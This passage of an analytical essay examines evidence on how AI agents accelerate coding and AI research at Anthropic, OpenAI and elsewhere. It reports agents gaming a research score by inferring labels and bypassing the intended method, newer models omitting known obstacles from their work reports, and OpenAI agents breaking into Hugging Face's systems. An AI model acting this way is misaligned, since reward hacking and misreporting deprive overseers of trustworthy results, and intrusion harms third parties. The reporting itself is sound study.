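The same iProUP column cites a Harvard study of 718 companies in which the time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 7 to 10.5 days with agents. The number of pull requests where reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. These figures would be strong evidence of the bottleneck, but the column gives no authors, title or method for the study, so it's best to treat them as a lead to follow up.

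Jellyfish, a company that collects data on engineering teams, describes a preliminary paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton that covers 500 companies and 100,000 engineers. The paper may belong to the same project, though neither account establishes a link. Chen and Stratton found that coding got faster but the number of features shipped did not increase significantly. Jellyfish adds that pull requests were moving through the pipeline faster in its own data, the opposite of what the 718-company figures indicate.

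Other large datasets mostly show signs of work queuing up. Faros compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that the median time in review rose by 441.5% and that 31.3% more pull requests were merged with no review. O'Reilly reports that activity rose 59% at CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically. But the median team's activity on the main branch, the shared version that releases normally come from, fell 7%. The share of builds that succeeded dropped to 70.8%, a five-year low. Faros and CircleCI have products to sell, but they would have little reason to invent a failure rate.

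*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares five agents with human contributors to open-source projects and finds that the agents' pull requests are merged faster on average. One possible explanation is that people give agents small, well-defined jobs. Another is that people don't review the agents' work closely. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no comment or review from anyone else. At the company with the mandate, however, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to a merge. Changes wait for review only where someone requires it, so a short wait doesn't necessarily mean that the process is working well.

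Reviewers may also be paying less attention to code that people write themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, and the rate for pull requests without detectable AI use fell to the level of those with it. AI tools may have written some of the code in which no AI use was detected, which would explain part of the convergence.

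### METR's trials, then and now

None of these studies assigned AI at random, but a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025 did. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) also examined where the time went. For the trial, METR had people label video of the work, with separate categories for waiting for the AI, reading its suggestions and cleaning up its code. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that developers often spent a lot of time making the AI's code fit the project.

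The result is now dated, since it comes from people who were using early 2025 tools on code they knew extremely well. But it fits the later evidence better than one might think. He and colleagues found little gain in old repositories and a gain of only about 12% in the initial jump after adoption.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and they submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

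The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged developers too.

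This can hide a speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 76. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial finds no effect.

The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the second trial, starts from an overall speed-up of about 6% and gets values from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. It uses assumptions that lean towards high speed-ups, so the upper end is more a test of how much selection could matter than an estimate.

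METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, and it is considering other study designs. One would assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would make it even harder to recruit those who rely on AI. METR has also surveyed people about the effect of AI tools around March 2026, asking separately about speed and the value of the work. METR (2026) calls surveys a "flawed but useful" complement to other evidence.

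Better recruitment wouldn't solve the problem of measuring time, because some developers in the second trial worked on other things while an agent was busy and couldn't say how long each task had taken. A developer might need four hours to do a task by hand, but finish three such tasks in six hours by running three agents at once. If she recorded six hours for each task, AI would appear to have made her 50% slower, while a count of her pull requests would show that her output had doubled.

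## Anthropic: how much of its own research Claude leads

METR's second trial ran into trouble because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Anthropic has tried a measure that avoids this problem, estimating how much of its AI research and development falls at each of Epoch AI's six levels. It published the first results on 17 September 2026. By August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 or above, Mint reports, and none was at AL5.

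Anthropic reported these figures itself. The index doesn't measure speed, and an agent can lead a task but take longer than a person would. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nevertheless calls the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Ghaffary also writes that Claude collaborates on about 90% of the work, including the 26% it leads. That leaves roughly two-thirds of all the work at AL3, where a person still directs each large step.

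### From chat messages to a percentage

Epoch AI proposed the scale because forecasters want to know how close AI is to doing AI research, but mostly extend trends that are easy to measure. To use the scale, Anthropic first had to find out what its research consists of day to day. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled its internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and drew about 15,000 tasks from them. It sorted these into 542 broad and narrow categories. The 378 narrowest would hold about 40 tasks each on average.

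Claude then examined how staff do each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Suppose one category is recovering a crashed training run. If a researcher has Claude read the logs, picks a likely cause from its answer and tells it what to change, that's AL3. If she just asks Claude to recover the run and checks that it worked, that's AL4.

To turn hundreds of ratings into one percentage, Anthropic also had to decide how much each category counts. Neither Mint nor Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains the weights, which could change the result a lot. If Claude led three of a laboratory's ten categories of work, and each of the three took up 2% of staff time, it would lead 30% of the categories but only 6% of the hours. If the three categories were large, the 30% could instead understate its share of the hours. So the 26% can't be read as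 a share of working hours, let alone of jobs.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also look more sudden than the change behind it, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. As a rough illustration, if the levels form a continuous scale and the work is spread along it in a bell curve, then having 26% of the work above 4 and 90% above 3 puts the August average at about 3.7. With the same spread, 1% above 4 in February puts that month's average at about 2.8. The share grew 26-fold while the average rose by slightly less than one level. That is a large change for six months, but a gradual one, and the share could keep climbing steeply for a while even if the models improved no faster than before.

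### How far to trust the ratings

Claude is grading its own contribution, and it isn't clear which way this would bias the result. If Claude always overrates its contribution slightly, the 26% is too high but the upward trend is probably real. A bias that changes over time would be worse because it could distort the trend. Agents leave detailed logs and people working by hand often don't, so a rater that depends on written records might find more AI involvement simply because agents have become more common.

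Dates are also hard to compare because the chart described in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, begins in August 2025, but its categories come from work that Anthropic was doing in July 2026. Tasks that people used to do and have since dropped may be missing. The July records may also include tasks that exist only because agents made them easy. If a team does 100 tasks itself and then has agents take on 35 extra ones that nobody would otherwise have done, agents lead 26% of the work, but people have handed over none of their own tasks. Anthropic's case can't be that extreme, given how much of its work is at AL3 or above, but some of the 26% may be new work.

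Anthropic could answer much of this by having staff and outsiders rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The records are private, so outsiders would need Anthropic's permission to do this. Campbell reports that Anthropic thinks other laboratories could produce the same index and third parties could validate it. The company also plans to embed outside evaluators, with access comparable to what its employees have.

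METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check so far. It is consistent with the zero at AL5, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outside checks also matter because a model that helps build its successor is attractive to investors, even when Anthropic presents it as a warning. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public.

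According to the same release, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Safety's share of the AI-driven part was about 12%. Raj relays the company's caution that compute is a poor measure of effort here, since safety research can take a lot of time without needing as many chips as training a frontier model. The figures also cover only one week, which is a short sample.

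### More code than people could have typed

According to Anthropic's essay of June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before the research preview of Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic counts only merged lines that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which also covers scripts and experimental code.

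The number of lines that each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026 as the agents worked for longer on their own. By the second quarter, the typical engineer was merging 8 times as many lines as in 2024. (The essay's introduction compares the present with 2021 to 2025 instead. That would be a larger claim, since output was already rising in 2025.)

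Claude's true share of the code is probably well above 80%. If an engineer merges 8 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything the engineer merged in 2024. It's hard to believe that people type more code now than before they had agents, and one employee says it has been about five months since they last wrote any. Anthropic explains that its tracing has gaps and that the remainder includes files that other programs generate automatically.

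Anthropic acknowledges that the figure of 8 overstates productivity. It says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one reason to pad them, but agents may still write longer code than people would for the same job. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap on GitHub, where lines of code rose far more than releases.

The March poll of 130 research staff provides a more useful figure. Their median estimate was that they produced 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and because METR has found that developers can overestimate their gains. Users of the strongest internal model later gave METR guesses of around 12 times, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.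 But Anthropic and METR collected their figures in different ways, so the figures don't establish a trend.

The poll left out work that nobody would have done without Claude. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge thought that a person would have needed four years. But as with the Bun rewrite, nobody was going to do the work by hand, so Anthropic gained a more reliable product rather than saving four years of labour.

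Anthropic also finds that staff correct Claude less and less. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines, and Claude tried one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging option. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days.

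Another Claude counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. This measure is reasonable if people check the work as carefully as before. Engineers who check less closely will also make fewer corrections, so some of the rise in the success rate could come from looser supervision. The mix of tasks also changes, which Anthropic says can move the rate in the short term.

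### Claude as a reviewer of code

With so much more code to check, Anthropic has given part of the reviewing to Claude too. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge and looks for bugs, security flaws and other defects. Anthropic tested the tool on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of those bugs before they reached users.

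That is better than it sounds, because these bugs had already got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time. But a test on known bugs doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug and still been useless. Anthropic doesn't say how many sound changes its reviewer would have objected to.

It's also uncertain whether the result carries over to the code that Anthropic merges now. The essay attributes the missed bugs to very good human engineers. Claude now writes most of the code, and a Claude reviewer may overlook the kinds of mistake Claude makes when writing code. The Kiro team runs its reviewers on different models to avoid this. The volume of code matters too. If each line is as likely as before to contain a serious bug and human reviewers catch the same share, eight times as much code brings eight times as many incidents. A tool that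 catches a third of the bugs would still leave more than five times as many incidents as before. To keep incidents at their old level, the code would have to be much better than before or the rest of the review much stricter.

### Making training code run faster

The essay includes two tests of research ability, one of which Anthropic repeats with each model it releases. In that test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

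This is the strongest result in the essay, in that the score is a measured time and doesn't depend on the judgment of Claude or the staff. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be taken for a speed-up in real training. Code that engineers have already spent months tuning leaves less room. The fair comparison is between models on the same task, which shows very large progress.

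Anthropic calls this kind of work "superhuman", which seems right compared with what a researcher can do in a working day. The essay doesn't say how much a researcher could speed up the work in a week or a month, so the fourfold speed-up can't be taken as a human limit. The task also has the two features that made Bun suitable for agents, a goal set by someone else and an automatic way to check each attempt. Much of the engineering in AI research has both features, but choosing an experiment usually doesn't.

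### Choosing the next step

To test that kind of choice, Anthropic searched real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Various Claude models suggested what to do next, based only on the work up to that point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

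Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, the margin of error on each figure is roughly eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real.

This doesn't show that Claude chooses better than the researchers do, because Anthropic selected moments when the human's choice had gone wrong, and the judge knew that it had. Almost any sensible alternative looks good next to a path that is known to have failed. Anthropic itself says this isn't a like-for-like comparison, and it uses the researcher's choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models.

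A footnote gives the more sobering half of the evidence. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Anthropic did this to check for bias, and it does show that the judge doesn't simply favour AI. It also allows a rough estimate of how Claude would do over a whole project. If a share d of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model's suggestion is better in

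0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

of cases. For a researcher who goes astray in one decision out of ten, that comes to about 24%. Claude would have the better idea more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours.

The sum understates Claude's ability a little, because some of the other 80% of suggestions may have been as good as the strong human move, and many real decisions are neither strong moves nor detours. Even so, the two results suggest that in spring 2026 Claude was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher. But researchers don't know at the time that they are on a detour, so they have to decide whether to take Claude's advice without the judge's hindsight.

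### What the staff still do

People at Anthropic still supply most of the research taste. Even in a safety project where agents designed every experiment, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. One employee says that humans have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

Anthropic's staff also review code, at least for now. They don't fully agree on how good Claude's code is, but many think it was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about equal. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's is as good as theirs, and to review it instead.

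Deciding what to work on has also become a larger job. Anthropic says its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so setting direction may grow beyond a single-digit percentage of the work.

Anthropic argues that most progress in AI doesn't depend on rare insights. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. This seems largely true of the work between breakthroughs. But somebody has to decide what to scale up, and a bad choice can waste weeks of computing time. The next-step test covers much smaller decisions within a single session.

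Some of the staff's comments are less cheerful. One employee says that on good days it feels as though nothing they do matters, and that on days when everything breaks they realise they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another misses the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Asking Claude is faster and leaves nobody owing a favour, but it gives people fewer reasons to talk to one another. Anthropic chose which comments to publish, so the selection can't show how common these feelings are. The first comment raises a practical concern, because someone who has lost track of the work is badly placed to judge which results to trust.

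### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic has also begun to estimate how much its research has accelerated, which neither the index nor the June figures measure. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, attributes two estimates to the company's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The estimated speed-up was 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a later card for a Haiku model. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the August 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

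On 5 November 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a fuller account "in the coming weeks". According to his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, the account will include Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress and explain where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the company planned to go public the same month. McCandlish also defended the redactions in METR's assessment, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the methods secret, but Anthropic could still publish the weights behind its index, or how often human raters agree with Claude's ratings.

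## OpenAI: the "research intern" and the work researchers keep

Anthropic's index rates how much of the company's research Claude leads. OpenAI has tried to measure how often agents finish the jobs its researchers give them, which is more concrete. It published the first results in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November.

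All the figures are self-reported, and OpenAI sells the agents. But it has published more of this data than Anthropic has, including some unflattering results. The first report also seems unlikely to be just advertising, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily around the same time, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

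### What counts as an intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it now says it has one. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

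The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may have. A system that finishes one three-day task in ten, with a researcher correcting it daily, would arguably qualify. OpenAI says its measurements support the claim, but the September text gives no success rate for tasks that would take a person days. The longest tasks it covers would take a person four to eight hours, and over half of the successful ones in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

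"Intern" is a fair word in one respect, since human interns are also rarely left to work alone for three days. It's less clear that the agents can reliably do several days' work, even with help.

### What an agent-workday measures

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was logging 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent that runs day and night logs three every 24 hours. The ratio measures how long agents ran, whether or not they achieved anything, although *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that it may sound like three additional researchers.

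| | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |
| Median researcher's daily usage | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile of daily usage | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The two numbers in the first row use different units. The October figure comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) states it per calendar day. If agents run seven days a week and people work five, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday. On that assumption, agent time grew about 2.6-fold in two months.

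The dollar amounts are what a customer would pay for the same usage. The median OpenAI researcher's usage in one day is worth nearly three times what the company with the mandate spent per developer on Claude Code in a month. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but the chips that run its agents can't do other work at the same time.

None of this shows how much research gets done. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that "output" for the typical research employee has risen 124-fold since December. "Output" here almost certainly means the text their agents generate. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI acknowledges that it also had much more compute than in 2025.

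A decline in requests for help is more informative. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went. Researchers probably wouldn't have asked colleagues for help less often if the agents' answers were usually bad.

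### How OpenAI estimates success

OpenAI uses an AI agent to classify the tasks that researchers give to their coding agents. The classifier looks for evidence of whether the coding agent succeeded, and OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. It groups the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. In the November report, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose as follows:

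| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Increases this large are probably not due to chance, even if each figure is based on only 50 sessions, the minimum for a point on September's graph. The method is more of a reason for caution than the sample size.

Excluding uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. Suppose 30 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are unclear. Excluding the unclear ones gives a success rate of 46% (30 out of 65), but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in open-ended research, where a disappointing result may mean the agent made a mistake or the idea was bad.

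The task lengths are also uncertain. METR times skilled people on its tasks, whereas OpenAI estimates how long a person would take. If those estimates are too high, some tasks in the two-to-four-hour group would take a person only an hour, and the agents would look more capable than they are.

OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of a certain kind of coding task, and never get better at either. If monitoring makes up 10% of the tasks in March and coding the rest, the overall success rate is 30%. If monitoring makes up 40% in October, the rate is 47%.

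Something like this may have happened, because use of agents for monitoring and technical help, both of which they do well, grew notably between January and August. But a change in delegation can also hide progress. Researchers are giving agents more high-level work over time, and harder tasks would lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate the two effects by recalculating October's rate with March's mix of tasks.

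### Where agents still need people

The November report's breakdown by kind of work is more useful for deciding what to delegate. OpenAI gives three of the rates below in its introduction, and the rates for technical questions and environments come from the Russian report.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
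| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

An agent monitoring a training run watches the readings and reports when something looks wrong. An agent launching a run has to get many settings right across many machines, and a mistake can waste expensive chip time. An environment is a set of problems with a way to score the answers, so whoever builds one has to decide what a good answer is. Deciding this is close to setting a goal, which people did in the Bun rewrite and in Anthropic's safety project.

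The lowest rate, for inference and serving code, is the most surprising. This code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users, and it's fairly easy to measure whether it is fast and correct. Claude did extremely well when Anthropic asked it to speed up a small training program. Much of the difference may be because that test was self-contained, while serving code has to fit into a large system that other people keep changing.

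According to a summary of the article by Udinmwen (2026), *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents "fail" 75% of complex inference coding tasks. That is an overstatement, because the other 25% includes only tasks that agents completed alone. Some of the 75% may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

The unaided success rate still matters because someone has to be available when an agent gets stuck. If a project needs new inference code, a training launch and monitoring, and success at each is independent, agents would complete all three unaided about 7% of the time. A researcher would have to step in on nearly every such project, even if agents did most of the work.

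Some researchers also complained, according to Infobae, that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", poor work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. Staff think they are still better than AI at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Faulty code often crashes, so the more serious problem for a supervisor may be a faulty analysis that produces a believable number and sends the next month of work in the wrong direction.

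Newer models may not make the checking easier. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, two models the company released in November were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, its September flagship, to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher running four or more agents at once has little time to read everything they did, and so depends heavily on those reports.

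OpenAI and academic partners found a similar need for checking in eight scientific software projects, mostly in biology. The agents finished well-defined jobs quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the results were scientifically correct, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software...* In one project, agents helped rebuild STAR, a program that works out where short pieces of genetic material belong in a genome. The new version gave the same result as the old one for about 99.8% of the yeast samples tested. Someone who understands the biology still has to decide whether the other 0.2% matters and which program is right.

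### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute.

The first answer implies a rough estimate of uplift. If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, its members think six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without. If output is proportional to headcount, that is an uplift of about 1.7. Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of about 4, but that was compared with having no AI at all. The two estimates could be compatible, because OpenAI's staff may have assumed they would keep older tools, and they may also value colleagues for reasons other than output.

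The gap between 40% and 30% suggests researchers find chips harder to spare than people. This fits OpenAI's expectation that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer combined with a model from 2024.

People still supplied most of the ideas. Researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, credited people with every key idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

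These are recollections, in which people may tend to credit themselves, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Still, the second pretraining researcher's account shows why it may become hard to say whose idea something was. One researcher told OpenAI they had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

OpenAI's usage data are only weak evidence on this point. Little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, but a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence, while the code for a project takes thousands of lines. An agent could therefore influence many decisions even if little of its output is planning.

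In absolute terms, human work is growing fastest in safety and alignment. Documented workweeks there rose 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Has performance on real tasks been flat?

In a September post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, technology writer Ramez Naam concluded from the first report's data that agents' performance on real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI said success rates had generally risen from January to July. Both could be right if Naam was describing agents working alone, because OpenAI's September rates appear to include tasks that succeeded with human help.

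The November figures are hard to reconcile with a flat trend up to October. Unaided success doubled on two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled on longer ones, and a change in delegation would have to be very large to explain the whole increase. But with figures for only two dates, we can't tell when the improvement happened. If most of it came after July, with newer models, Naam could still be right about the earlier months. OpenAI also updated its method between the reports, so joining the two sets of results into one trend line would be a mistake.

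Naam made a stronger argument later, in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He acknowledged growth but argued that it was much slower than benchmarks and forecasts imply. He puts the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks and 9 minutes for Google's. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

A rough calculation shows how Naam and OpenAI can draw such different conclusions from similar data. METR's kind of S-shaped curve can pass through the two success rates for each month, with the tasks placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of the two groups on a logarithmic scale. It gives these horizons:

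| Time horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, so they are less reliable than the 50% ones. But the pattern makes sense, because agents may have become much better at long tasks while still failing at some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing context. That would raise the 50% horizon quickly while barely changing the 80% horizon.

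Based on these numbers, a manager could leave only very small jobs unchecked, if any. But a 50% chance of success may be good enough when the result is easy to check and the agent can try again.

Naam also says that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one. Some of that gap may come from different measures of task length. He notes that METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the remaining gap could be closer to threefold.

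OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's figure for the frontier since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 1.17 times as high, but that ratio isn't a reliable measure of acceleration, because the periods and the versions of the index differ. OpenAI also cautions that its models score higher on its own version than on the original.

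Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on Epoch AI's current scale corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon on METR's tasks. At 16.4 points a year, that horizon should grow nearly fourfold in seven months, whereas the rough fit to OpenAI's real tasks shows growth by a factor of 1.3. This supports Naam's view that benchmark gains overstate how much more work people can safely leave to agents, but it doesn't support the word "flat".

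The index also rose much more steadily than the use of agents, which grew elevenfold between May and October. One reason may be that the models OpenAI could test by autumn came partly from research done before the surge. The extra agent time may also be producing a lot of work that doesn't improve the models.

If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, as it did between March and October on the rough fit, it would reach about 23 hours by March 2028. Agents would then complete, without help, about half of the tasks that take a person three working days. This extrapolation from two dates is little better than a guess, but it suggests how ambitious OpenAI's target is. People could leave such a research intern alone about half the time, but they would still need to choose its tasks.

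## Giving agents a whole research problem

OpenAI's figures mostly cover tasks that a researcher had separated from a larger project. Other teams have given agents a whole problem and left them to come up with ideas, run the experiments and decide what to try next. In two such projects at Anthropic, the agents outscored human researchers. In a third, led from Princeton University, experts rejected both papers that the agents wrote. The second Anthropic project and the Princeton project both used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain their different results.

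### A weak teacher and a strong student

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. One open question is how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a small version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with a weak model standing in for the human supervisor and a stronger model for the AI. In the main test, the weak model labels which of two chatbot replies is better, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. With a good training method, the strong model can end up more accurate than the weak one.

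The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model when it trains on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time scores 50%. A score of 0% means the student is no better than its teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 97%. The copies' work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing.

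The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked far more hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could select whatever happened to do well on that test. But Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also scored 94% on maths problems and 47% on coding problems, so it didn't work only on the chatbot data. The second-best method scored 75% on maths and made the coding results worse.

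Before the agents started, people chose the problem, built the datasets and defined the score. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, or somewhat less than 69%. They also did worse with a fixed workflow, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had tried their ideas in small tests.

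The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed one answer at a time and used the effect on the score to work out the correct labels. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of this. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified these entries, but it couldn't have done so from the score alone, because they raised it.

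When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it raised the score by half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post it had scored 78%, well below the record. The trial therefore shows that one good method didn't transfer, but provides little evidence about the best one. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences was at fault, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were found on.

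### Ten failures and 28 researchers

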